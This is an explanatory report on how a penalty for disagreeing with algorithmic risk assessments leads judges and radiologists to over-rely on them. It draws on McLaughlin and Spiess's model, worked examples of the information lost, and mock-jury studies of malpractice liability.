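# Over-reliance on algorithmic risk assessments by judges and doctors: why it can make human decisions less informative

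## Risk assessments, recommendations and what a decision reveals

An algorithmic risk assessment is a statistical estimate of how likely a bad outcome is in a particular case. In the United States, judges consult these estimates when deciding whom to release before trial and what sentences to impose. Doctors consult them when deciding whom to test or treat. The estimate usually comes as a risk score, which is a number or a label such as "high", and often with a recommendation for what to do based on that score. In most of these settings, a person still makes the final decision, partly for accountability and partly because that person may have information about the case that the algorithm lacks.

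The second reason depends on that knowledge affecting the decision. If judges and doctors follow a score even when their own evidence favours the other action, their decisions no longer reflect that evidence, and the court or hospital does not get the human judgement it pays for. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether the disregarded evidence was any good.

### A bail hearing and a mammogram

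In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first appearance hearing decides whether an arrested person can leave on a signature bond, a written promise to return to court, or must deposit cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the information available to the judge there. In some cases court staff supplied a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool. The printout gave risk scores for missing court and for new crime, an overall recommendation, and the age and criminal history on which these were based. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes added how long the person had lived in the area, whether they had a job and whether family lived nearby. The prosecutor sometimes added details of the incident or of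 the person's record. The judge could accept the recommendation, modify it or ignore it.

The judge's private information is whatever the judge knows about the case that is not among the algorithm's inputs. It can include things a lawyer said in open court, so it need not be secret. How much of it the judge has depends on the procedure and the tool. In the four Utah counties studied in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), judges make the first release decision from an electronic file, without a hearing or any statement from the defendant or the lawyers. Beyond the charges and the criminal record, they have little more than the officer's affidavit of a paragraph or two. In New York City, the bench card that the Criminal Justice Agency (CJA, 2026) provides for judges lists community ties among the factors in the city's own release assessment. Knowing that a defendant has family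 in the neighbourhood is therefore private information for a judge using the PSA, but in New York the score may already reflect it.

In an invented but ordinary medical case, a radiologist reads a screening mammogram with the help of software trained on past images with known diagnoses. The software outlines a dense patch and gives it a high score. The radiologist looks at the same image, but she also knows from the patient's notes that a surgeon once removed a benign lump from that spot, which can leave a scar that looks like a tumour. She then decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. Some of her private information is harder to list than a lawyer's remarks, because her training may let her notice something in the image that the software's score does not reflect.

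Judges and doctors both choose between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action, detaining the defendant or recalling the patient, guards against the bad outcome. The risky action is to release the defendant or order no further test. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe both decisions in these terms and assume that the human and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. The judge learns something from the defendant's answers in court, while the algorithm condenses patterns from a large database of past defendants. There would be little reason to combine the two if either already had all the other's information.

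### From a score to a recommendation

The PSA is simple enough to compute by hand. Its nine factors cover age, the current charge, pending charges, convictions, missed court dates and past incarceration. Researchers chose them by analysing 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for theft, and he has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. Under the point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the pending charge adds 1 point to his missed-court total, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2. Those 4 points convert to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For new arrests, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the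 missed date, and the total of 7 converts to a score of 5.

A local grid then assigns a recommended action to each pair of scores. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a 4 and a 5 lead to release with a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week. If the same man had once served a sentence of incarceration, 2 more points would raise his new-arrest score to 6. A 6 on either scale leads to "No Release Recommended" if the charge makes him eligible for detention. The recommendation changes because 6 is a cutoff, a score at which the recommended action switches.

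Suppose his lawyer explains that he missed the court date because he was in hospital. The formula can't take this into account. Without the missed date, he would score 3 and 4, and the grid would place him one monitoring level lower, with monthly contact. A judge who believes the lawyer, and so thinks the missed date doesn't indicate risk, has private information that would lower his monitoring by one level. Mapping Pretrial Risk, a website about American pretrial tools, notes that both sides in New Jersey may argue that the PSA misses personal circumstances, and that the judge may depart from the framework.

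Where to put a cutoff is a policy choice about how many unnecessary detentions a jurisdiction will accept to prevent one missed hearing or new crime. Imai and colleagues point out in their Utah paper that a risk score predicts what would happen without an intervention, not whether the intervention would help. People often read a high score as advice to intervene anyway. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports users of the PSA, rejects the word "recommendations" for its own grid in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*. It calls the listed conditions "presumptive", a starting point for the judge, and leaves detention off the grid. New Jersey, by contrast, uses the word "recommendations" in its framework's title. The difference may be slight for a judge, since in both places an official document ties a score to an action.

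COMPAS, a commercial system that courts in Wisconsin, Florida and elsewhere have used, converts a raw score into a rank from 1 to 10 and labels it low, medium or high risk. *The Impact of Model Output Transformations on ROC*, a blog post by pmbaumgartner on the tool's accuracy, gives the ranges as 1 to 4 for low, 5 to 7 for medium and 8 to 10 for high. The label doesn't recommend an action, though "high" clearly suggests one. Users can also easily misjudge what the score includes. Critics had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but the company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. A judge who assumes that the score reflects all 137 may disregard a fact that the formula never used.

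Virginia built a sentencing instrument to find people who could safely avoid prison. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) traces it to 1994, when legislators asked whether such an instrument could select the lowest-risk 25% of prison- or jail-bound drug and property offenders for other sanctions. Courts have used it statewide since 2002. It applies only to people for whom the ordinary guidelines recommend incarceration, and a low enough score adds a recommendation for an alternative. A separate instrument for sex offenders makes the recommendations harsher as scores rise. At 28 points, the guidelines always recommend prison and the top of the sentencing range rises by 50%. The increase is 100% at 34 points and 300% at 44.

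Clinical tools also use cutoffs. Image-reading software marks a region when its score passes a set level. Other diagnostic tools use vital signs and laboratory results to calculate the risk of a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and raise an alert when that risk passes a threshold. Even when a tool shows the doctor only a probability, a high one is an implied recommendation to test.

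### Following, overriding and over-relying

Adherence is how often the final decision matches the recommendation, whether or not that decision is right. An override is a final decision that goes against the recommendation. Both measures depend on what counts as a match. In fiscal year 2025, Virginia's instrument recommended an alternative sanction for about half of the 4,225 people assessed, and judges gave one to 49.3% of that half. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission reports 88.4% agreement for the whole group because it also counts ordinary guideline sentences as agreement.

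Over-reliance, a narrower idea, means following a recommendation when the person's own evidence, properly combined with it, favours the other action. A radiologist who recalls a healthy patient on the software's advice has not over-relied if the scar was faint and the score very high, since a sensible person with the same evidence would have done the same. Recalling the patient would be over-reliance if the notes made the scar by far the more likely explanation. An outsider who sees only the result cannot tell these cases apart, so neither high adherence nor a single bad outcome establishes over-reliance.

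Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking the evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, such as recalling a patient because of a mark that the notes would have explained, and errors of omission, such as missing a tumour that the software left unmarked. Automation bias is one of several causes of over-reliance. A judge can also over-rely on an algorithm after checking the evidence. For example, she may read the whole file, conclude that the defendant is safe to release, and still detain him because she fears being blamed if she is wrong.

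### What a colleague can learn from a decision

The informativeness of a decision is how much it reveals about the human's private information to an observer who already knows the recommendation. If a doctor always follows the tool's recommendation, a colleague who knows it can predict the doctor's choice and so learns nothing from it.

A hypothetical example illustrates the cases between that extreme and full use of the doctor's knowledge. The software recommends recall for 100 patients. The notes for 20 of them contain evidence of an old scar that, properly weighed, makes recall unnecessary. A colleague knows the software's recommendations and the 20% figure but has not seen the notes.

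| What the radiologist does | Patients not recalled | Scar evidence among those not recalled | Scar evidence among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on all scar evidence | 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Acts only on the five clearest cases | 5 | 5 of 5 | 15 of 95 |
| Always follows the software | 0 | no such patients | 20 of 100 |
| Skips recall for 20 patients at random | 20 | about 4 of 20 | about 16 of 80 |

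When the radiologist acts on all the scar evidence, her colleague can tell from her choice what the notes contained. When she acts only on the clearest cases, the colleague still learns a lot from an override, but overrides are rare, and a recall only lowers the colleague's estimate from 20% to about 16%. When she always follows the software, the estimate stays at 20%. It also stays at 20% when she overrides the software at random, even though she then does so as often as when she acts on all the scar evidence. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how informative her decisions are.

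The colleague could be a second reader, or an auditor checking whether the software mistakes scars for tumours. If radiologists always follow the software, the auditor can't learn anything about its mistakes from their decisions. Someone who had not seen the recommendations could still learn from those decisions, but only what the software had calculated.

### Better decisions and informative decisions

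A tool can improve decisions even when those decisions stop reflecting the human's own evidence. Suppose that radiologists working alone judge 80 of every 100 difficult cases correctly, the software judges 88 correctly, and a radiologist who combined both judgments well would get 92 right. Radiologists who start copying the software gain 8 correct decisions, and a hospital that compared results before and after would be right to report an improvement. But their decisions no longer reflect anything they know themselves, and they miss the 4 additional correct decisions that combining both judgments would have produced. Those 4 are the gain from complementarity, which means that human and algorithm together do better than either alone.

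A radiologist who follows every hunch over the software's recommendation makes very informative decisions, but quite possibly worse ones. A drop in informativeness isn't always a mistake, either. If a score is close to certain, a note about a scar shouldn't change the action, and a careful radiologist will follow the score every time. The drop is harmful in the case McLaughlin and Spiess model, where people follow a recommendation more than the evidence warrants because erring against it is worse for them personally.

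### Three positions

One view is that deference wastes knowledge, because judges and doctors have evidence that would improve on the algorithm's advice but hold it back. They may do so, for instance, because a release that goes wrong looks worse when the tool had advised detention. On this view, the remedy is to change how tools give advice or what happens to people who depart from it.

Others hold that deference removes noise. Much of what a judge adds to a score may be mood, habit or misplaced confidence in a courtroom impression, and it varies between judges. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research takes a mild version of this position. In its guide, the organization lists facts outside the PSA that judges should weigh, such as employment, housing and what victims say. But it also tells jurisdictions to limit the situations that justify an exception, because exceptions might otherwise "overshadow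 the rule" and make decisions inconsistent. If most overrides are noise, little useful information is lost when judges defer to the score.

A third group of findings suggests that deference is rarer than feared. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from Dane County, where the judge decided against the PSA's recommendation in about a quarter of the cases in which it was provided. The other three quarters are weak evidence of deference, since the judge may have reached the same conclusion independently.

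To know whether deference wastes human knowledge or just removes noise, researchers have to check whether overrides reflect real information about the defendant or patient. They also have to compare decisions made with and without the tool to learn how common deference is. The answers may differ by setting, since a Utah judge with a two-paragraph affidavit has much less to add than a radiologist with years of a patient's records.

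## How a cost of disagreeing makes decisions less informative

McLaughlin and Spiess built their model around the deviation penalty, which is the extra harm a judge suffers from an error if she made it by going against the tool's advice. They proved that this penalty makes her follow the advice more often and makes her decisions worse, even if she weighs the advice correctly.

### The judge's choice

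In the model, a judge chooses an action A, which is either safe (detain the defendant) or risky (release him). The outcome Y is bad if the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime once released, and good otherwise. The judge has private information H (for human), and the tool has its own signal M (for machine). Some facts, such as the charge, are available to both. The tool derives a recommendation R from M, and the judge sees R but not M.

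The judge can make two kinds of error. Needlessly detaining someone costs the public c_I, and releasing someone who then fails costs it c_II. She takes these costs as seriously as the public does, but she also bears a personal penalty for errors made against the tool's advice. If the tool recommended detention and she releases a defendant who fails, the error costs her c_II + Δ_II. If the tool recommended release and she needlessly detains the defendant, the error costs her c_I + Δ_I. She faces no extra penalty for an override that turns out well, or for an error made in following the advice. Her preferences are therefore recommendation-dependent, meaning that the advice changes what she wants to do as well as what she believes.

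Let q be the probability the judge assigns to a bad outcome after combining her evidence with the recommendation. Without penalties, releasing the defendant has an expected cost of q × c_II, and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_I. Releasing is at least as good when q × c_II ≤ (1 − q) × c_I, which rearranges to q ≤ c_I/(c_I + c_II). McLaughlin and Spiess call this cutoff p*. It is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 25% if a failed release is three times as bad as a needless detention.

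A recommendation to detain raises the judge's perceived cost of releasing to q × (c_II + Δ_II). The same rearrangement then gives a lower cutoff, so she needs stronger evidence before she will release. A recommendation to release raises her perceived cost of detaining to (1 − q) × (c_I + Δ_I), and the cutoff goes up.

| Situation | The judge releases if q is at most | With error costs of 1 and penalties of 2 |
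|---|---|---|
| No penalty | c_I / (c_I + c_II) | 50% |
| Penalty, tool recommends detention | c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) | 25% |
| Penalty, tool recommends release | (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I) | 75% |

Suppose the tool recommends detaining a defendant who the judge thinks has a 40% chance of failing. If either error costs 1 and there is no penalty for disagreeing, the expected cost is 0.4 for releasing him and 0.6 for detaining him, so she releases him. A penalty of 2 raises the cost of a failed release from 1 to 3 and the expected cost of releasing him to 1.2, so she detains him. Her estimate is 40% in both cases and already gives the recommendation its proper weight, so the penalty pushes her further toward detention than her estimate justifies.

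### More adherence and worse decisions

Adherence never falls, and usually rises, as the penalty grows (Proposition 1 of the paper). This is because the penalty moves the cutoff but doesn't change the evidence, and so doesn't change q. When the tool recommends detention, the judge still detains everyone she would have detained before, and now also detains those whose q lies between the new cutoff and the old one.

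By the same proposition, the probability that the judge overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong falls to zero as both penalties grow without limit. Overrides need not disappear, because a penalty on errors does not deter someone who is certain. A doctor can still ignore an alert for appendicitis if she knows that the patient has no appendix. This makes it harder to judge people by how often their overrides succeed. Under a heavy penalty, people override only when they are surest, so a high success rate may reflect fear of the penalty as much as skill.

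According to Proposition 2, the public's expected loss also rises or stays the same as either penalty grows. The harm comes from the same band of cases. With error costs of 1 and a penalty of 2, the judge detains defendants whose q is between 25% and 50%, although the public would be better off if she released them. For the defendant at 40%, the public's expected loss rises from 0.4 to 0.6. No gain elsewhere offsets this, because without the penalty she was already making the best decision her evidence allowed.

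The damage depends on how many cases fall within the band. If the judge's evidence usually leaves little doubt, q is usually close to 0 or 1 and the penalty rarely changes her decision. If errors are likely whatever she does, q is in the middle in many cases, and the penalty may determine her decision in most of them. Both propositions hold however the human and machine signals are related, so they don't depend on the simplifications in the example that follows.

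### A worked example

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the model with H and M as two independent numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The outcome is bad if they add up to 1 or more. The judge sees H, and the tool recommends detention when M is above 1/2. The paper leaves the two error costs as symbols. This report sets both to 1 to calculate the figures below, so the expected loss equals the error rate.

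A judge without the tool knows only H. The chance that M is large enough to bring the total to 1 is H, so q = H and she releases when H is at most 1/2. Her chance of error is H when she releases and 1 − H when she detains, which averages 0.25 over all values of H.

A recommendation to detain means that M is above 1/2. This doubles q to 2H for H up to 1/2 and makes a bad outcome certain for higher values. Without a penalty, the judge releases when 2H is at most 1/2, or H is at most 1/4. With Δ_II = 2, she releases when 2H is at most 1/4, or H is at most 1/8. If 64 defendants with a detention recommendation are spread evenly over the values of H, she releases 16 of them without the penalty and 8 with it.

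| Penalty Δ_II | Released | Released and failed | Detained | Needlessly detained | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 56 | 9 | 10 |
| Without limit | 0 | 0 | 64 | 16 | 16 |

Failures among released defendants fall from 4 to 1 and then to none. Needless detentions rise from 4 to 9 and then to 16, but no one can observe them, because a person in jail cannot show that he would have come to court. A court that counted only the failures would conclude that the penalty had improved its decisions.

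The error rate after a detention recommendation is therefore 8/64, or 0.125, without a penalty, 0.156 with a penalty of 2, and 0.25 as the penalty grows without limit. The other half of defendants get a release recommendation, where Δ_II doesn't apply, so their error rate stays at 0.125. Averaging the two halves gives an overall loss of 0.125 without a penalty, 0.141 with a penalty of 2, and 0.1875 in the limit. If Δ_I also grows without limit, the judge copies every recommendation and the loss is 0.25, which is no better than she would do without the tool.

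### The information lost, in bits

Informativeness in the same example can be measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a more predictable answer contains less. Once an observer knows the recommendation, the judge's action depends only on H, so the information it gives about H depends only on how predictable the action is. If she releases a share s of defendants, her action gives −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) bits of information about H.

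| Situation | Expected loss | Bits about H after a detention recommendation | Bits about H, average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.25 | no recommendation | 1 |
| Advice, no penalty | 0.125 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Advice, Δ_II = 2 | 0.141 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Advice, Δ_II without limit | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Advice, both penalties without limit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The first drop, from 1 bit to 0.81, is harmless because it comes from the judge using the tool's advice well. When the tool recommends detention, detention is usually right, so she chooses it three times in four. This makes her choice easier to predict, but it also halves the loss. Only the drop below 0.81 is waste, so an auditor should compare an assisted judge with one who uses the same advice well, not with one who has no advice.

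A small penalty reduces the information in the judge's decisions by a larger percentage than it increases the loss from them. With a penalty of 0.2, the loss after a detention recommendation rises by less than 1%, while the information falls by about 5%, measured in bits. The penalty first changes decisions about defendants the judge was nearly indifferent about, and changing those decisions does the public very little harm. An institution that tracked only its error rate might not notice the effect of a small penalty.

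Counting bits puts every way of deciding on a single scale. A stricter standard, named after the statistician David Blackwell, ranks one signal above another only if it is at least as useful to everyone, whatever they want to do with it. Xu (2024) notes in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* that this standard leaves some pairs of signals unranked. The decisions of the penalised and unpenalised judges are one such pair. When the unpenalised judge goes against a detention recommendation, an observer can infer a 25% chance of failure, and when she follows it, 92%. With a penalty of 2, the figures are 12.5% and 84%. Blackwell's standard ranks one yes-or-no signal above another only if its range contains the other's, and here neither range contains the other.

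The penalised judge's rare releases would be more useful to an auditor looking for cases where the tool was almost certainly wrong, but the unpenalised judge's decisions would be better for learning which detentions were justified. If the penalty is large enough to stop all disagreement, the judge jails every defendant with a detention recommendation, and the observer's estimate stays at 75% for all of them.

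### When advice is worse than none

Advice that people interpret correctly can't make their decisions worse on average if there is no penalty for disagreeing with it, because they can always ignore it. By Proposition 2, this guarantee no longer holds once there is a penalty. Suppose that half of all defendants would fail if released, that a judge's own evidence is right 80% of the time and the tool is right 70% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 38 of every 100 cases, and the judge is right in 24 of these and the tool in 14. Without a penalty, she would follow her own evidence whenever they disagreed and be right 80 times in 100, the same as without the tool. If she defers to the tool to avoid the penalty, she loses 24 correct decisions and gains 14, so she is right 70 times in 100.

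Modest penalties are enough for this. With error costs of 1, she defers once both penalties are above about 0.71, because 14 errors at a cost of 1.71 each weigh as much as 24 at a cost of 1. If only releases against advice carry a penalty, she defers only when the tool recommends detention and is right 75 times in 100, which is still worse than having no tool. When the penalties are very large, changing the risk level at which the tool recommends detention doesn't help, because someone who always follows a tool can't outperform it.

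Whether it is still useful to let such a judge decide depends on how much her evidence can change her decision. Xu models a principal who can either act on an algorithm's prediction or leave the decision to an agent who has private information but different aims. Leaving it to the agent helps only if, for each of the two actions, the agent could see evidence strong enough that both of them would choose it. Xu's agent has fixed aims and faces no penalty that depends on the advice, but the same reasoning applies to a judge once the tool has recommended detention.

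Suppose her cutoff is 25%, the public's is 50%, and she must judge whether to believe a lawyer's explanation for a missed court date. If q is 30% when she believes the lawyer and 80% when she doesn't, she detains the defendant either way. The public then gains nothing from asking her, even though it would want the defendant released if she believed the lawyer. If believing the lawyer puts q at 20% instead, she releases the defendant when she believes the explanation, and the public benefits from her having heard it.

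### Risk scores without a recommendation

A risk score gives the judge more information than a recommendation, but she still faces the penalty for disagreeing if she, or the people who may later criticise her, read a high score as advice to detain. McLaughlin and Spiess extend the model to this case. In their second example, the chance of a bad outcome is the average of H and M, both error costs are 1, and the judge sees a score that gives the probability of a bad outcome based on M alone. A score above 50% counts as an implied recommendation to detain.

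Without a penalty, she would release about half the defendants whose scores are just above or just below 50%. If Δ_II is 1, she still releases half of those just below 50% but only a sixth of those just above it. If Δ_II is 2, she releases nobody above 50%. The defendants just above and just below 50% are almost identical, so this sudden change in her decisions can't come from the evidence.

McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for a penalty that grows gradually with the score. Suppose the penalty for a failed release is twice the score, and the penalty for a needless detention is twice the probability that the defendant would do well. A score of 60% then lowers the judge's cutoff from 50% to 45%, and a score of 70% lowers it to 40%. This would distort her decisions at almost every score but never make them jump, so a researcher who looked only for a jump would miss the effect.

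In the model, a judge who already has the full score gains nothing from an explicit recommendation based on it, because the recommendation provides no new information and can only introduce a penalty for disagreeing. McLaughlin and Spiess propose tools that recommend the more distorting action less often or withhold some advice.

### Loss aversion and other kinds of cost

McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the penalty from loss aversion, so it need not come from an employer or the press. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, and it is central to the prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In McLaughlin and Spiess's derivation (Proposition 11), the judge compares each result with what would have happened if she had followed the recommendation.

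Suppose the tool recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant. If he does well, she has avoided a needless detention and feels a gain of c_I. If he fails, she is worse off by c_II than if she had followed the advice, and she multiplies that loss by a factor λ greater than 1. She therefore releases only if q × λc_II is no more than (1 − q) × c_I. This is the earlier condition with Δ_II = (λ − 1)c_II. The same steps after a release recommendation give Δ_I = (λ − 1)c_I. If she feels losses twice as strongly as gains (λ = 2), the penalty equals the ordinary cost of the error. With error costs of 1, her cutoff is then 33% after a detention recommendation and 67% after a release recommendation.

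This version makes a more specific prediction, that the penalty is proportional to how bad the error is. If a failed release is three times as bad as a needless detention, the penalty for a failed release against advice is three times the penalty for a needless detention against advice. This version also implies that shielding judges from criticism wouldn't remove the penalty, since it comes from how they feel about their own mistakes.

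Some costs of disagreeing apply whether or not the decision turns out to be wrong, as when a doctor may have to justify every override in writing. In a variant of their model, McLaughlin and Spiess add a flat cost d for departing from a recommendation to detain, and the cutoff becomes (c_I − d)/(c_I + c_II). If each error costs 1, a flat cost of 0.5 lowers the cutoff to 25%, the same as a penalty of 2 on errors. But a flat cost can also change the decision of a judge who is certain. If it is larger than the cost of a needless detention, she will follow a recommendation to detain even a defendant she knows to be safe.

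Work on hotel pricing suggests that a fixed amount of effort can keep people from acting on what they know. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of research in the journal *Management Science*, describes a study by Garcia and colleagues of managers who received price recommendations but could leave the old price in place with almost no effort. The managers knew useful things that the algorithm did not, yet they changed prices too rarely, and handing pricing over to the algorithm substantially improved results. The effort in this study came from changing a price rather than from disagreeing with the algorithm, but in both cases a person who has relevant information may not find it worth acting on.

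### Where the argument can fail

In the model, the judge and the public want the same thing apart from the penalty. If they don't, a penalty can help. Suppose a judge regards a failed release as a third as bad as a needless detention, while the public regards them as equally bad. Her cutoff is 75% when it should be 50%. A penalty of two thirds lowers it to 50% after a detention recommendation. In the uniform example, this reduces the loss in those cases from 0.156 to 0.125, but it also reduces the information in her decisions from 0.95 bits to 0.81. Her loss without the penalty is the same as that of the judge with a penalty of 2, whose decisions contain 0.54 bits, so informativeness alone doesn't show which of two judges decides better. The same penalty would make an overly strict judge's decisions worse.

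A more basic assumption is that q is correct. The judge in the model reads her own evidence accurately, so every unpenalised override improves the expected result. If most overrides are noise, this assumption is wrong. Suppose a judge believes her impressions are right 80% of the time, but they are no better than a coin toss, and the tool is right 70% of the time. Without a penalty, she is right in half of all cases. A penalty that makes her defer to the tool raises that to 70%. The harm from a penalty therefore depends on whether people have useful private information and can weigh it properly.

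In a companion paper, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) rely less on a detailed account of how people reason. They describe each person's response by whether that person complies with the algorithm's recommendation and what that person would decide without one. They apply this approach to an online experiment that simulates hiring.

People can also have an incentive to disagree with an algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who makes forecasts with an algorithm's help and wants his manager to think he is skilled. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm and unskilled workers are less accurate, so unskilled workers should always follow it. But if they did, every override would come from a skilled worker, and an unskilled worker could pass as skilled simply by disagreeing. Unskilled workers therefore override the algorithm some of the time, and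 their employers can end up with forecasts less accurate than the algorithm's own. The deviation penalty is in effect negative here, which produces more overrides but makes each one a weaker sign that the person knew something.

McLaughlin and Spiess's model also assumes the deviation penalty, without data showing that any judge or doctor faces one or how large it is. Frequent adherence doesn't prove that a penalty exists, as people may also over-rely on advice because they combine it badly with their own evidence. There is some evidence for a closely related incentive. Albright (2023), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations made bail judges more lenient, a result consistent with the advice protecting them from blame if a released defendant reoffended. In the model, if that protection halved the cost of a failed release, the cutoff for detention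 would rise from 50% to 67% after a release recommendation. A penalty of 1 for needlessly detaining against advice would have the same effect, so it may be impossible to tell from decisions alone whether a judge fears disagreeing with the tool or feels protected when she agrees.

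## Where the cost of disagreeing comes from

A radiologist who disagrees with diagnostic software and turns out to be wrong may have to defend her decision to a jury. Nobody can sue a bail judge over a ruling, but in many places voters can remove her. Lawsuits and elections are therefore the most likely sources of a deviation penalty, and researchers have looked for evidence of both. The evidence is stronger for doctors, although it comes from mock juries.

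### A missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. One group read a version without AI. The others read that software had also examined the scan and had either flagged the abnormality or found nothing, and some of them were told the software's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the results for the brain bleed. The same team used that case again in a study published in March 2026, which Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises.

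| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also found nothing | 50% |
| AI also found nothing, and participants knew its error rate | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| Later study: AI flagged the bleed, radiologist read the scan once | nearly 75% |
| Later study: AI flagged the bleed, radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the flag | 53% |

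When the AI had flagged the lung cancer, participants sided with the plaintiff 78.7% of the time, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). This was again more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

The deviation penalty corresponds to the 23-percentage-point gap between missing the bleed when the software flagged it and missing it when the software did too. Compared with having no AI, disagreeing with the software added about 17 points and agreeing with it subtracted about 6. The 6-point drop could easily be due to chance, since each group had at most about 260 people.

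A verdict against the radiologist was therefore about 1.46 times as likely if she had overridden the software. If her cost of a miss rose by the same factor, the penalty would be 0.46 times the ordinary cost, and a 50% cutoff for ordering a follow-up test would fall to about 41%. That is a much smaller shift than the penalty of 2 produced in the earlier examples. The real shift could be even smaller, because she also cares about the patient, whose injury is the same whether or not she overrode the software. It could also be larger, because the patient may be more likely to sue if she ignored a warning.

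Radiologists fared better when participants knew how often the software was wrong. When both the radiologist and the software had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the software's clear readings are wrong cut the share who sided with the plaintiff from a half to a third. Bettelheim reports that error rates also helped radiologists who had contradicted the software. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to assume AI gets everything right. Suppose that only 20 of every 100 scans the software flags show a real bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a flag is then usually right, and a juror who knows the figure has less reason to think that any careful doctor would have followed the flag.

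The later study, with 282 participants, compared two versions of a case in which the radiologist disagreed with the software. In one of them, she read the scan before seeing the software's flag and again afterwards. This reduced the share of participants who thought she had failed in her duty of care from nearly 75% to 53%, about the level without AI in the first study. In this case, a second reading removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing. The researchers did not examine why. Jurors may be punishing apparent carelessness more than disagreement, and reading the scan before seeing the flag is evidence that the radiologist used her own judgement. Nobody yet knows whether reading twice would also protect her when the software misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

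### Blame for following advice

Doctors can also face blame for doing what the software recommended. Some legal scholars expected this to discourage doctors from using AI. Malpractice law favours customary treatment, so a doctor who followed unusual advice from a computer would risk liability if the treatment harmed the patient.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, on a scale from 1 to 7 where a higher rating means less blame.

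| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |

Going against the AI lowered the doctor's score by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave. Giving the nonstandard dose lowered it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended that dose. Following unusual advice therefore brought more blame than following ordinary advice, as the legal scholars had feared. But a doctor who received unusual advice scored higher if she followed it (5.09) than if she gave the standard dose instead (4.55). Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability law may even encourage doctors to accept AI recommendations.

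A doctor who accepts the advice can still be held liable. Half the participants in the brain-bleed case sided against a radiologist whose software had made the same mistake. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a review by Johns Hopkins researchers, which found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. It also describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death after the use of a heart-screening tool, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

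Blame of this kind creates a deviation penalty only if it is greater for errors made against advice than for errors made following it, as it was in both sets of experiments.

### From mock verdicts to real lawsuits

Participants in these studies read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides and then deliberate together. An expert could explain that the software often raises false alarms, or that any competent radiologist would have looked again after a flag, and either point might influence jurors more than the flag. Tobia and colleagues list the lack of competing experts as a limitation of their study. They also excluded about a third of the people who completed it, mostly for failing comprehension checks, although including them did not change the results.

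Few real cases are available to compare with the mock verdicts. Penn State points out that most malpractice claims settle out of court on terms the public can't see, and that the rest take years. Mock verdicts may still matter for settlements, because each side bargains based on what it thinks a jury would do. But they can't show how often an override leads to a claim, or how much a settlement rises when the patient's lawyer learns that the software had flagged the scan.

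The experiments also begin after a patient has been harmed. A doctor deciding whether to override the algorithm has to consider both how likely harm is and how a jury would react to it. If she is nearly certain the recommended dose would injure the patient, rejecting it may be safer legally as well as medically, even though she would be blamed more if she turned out to be wrong.

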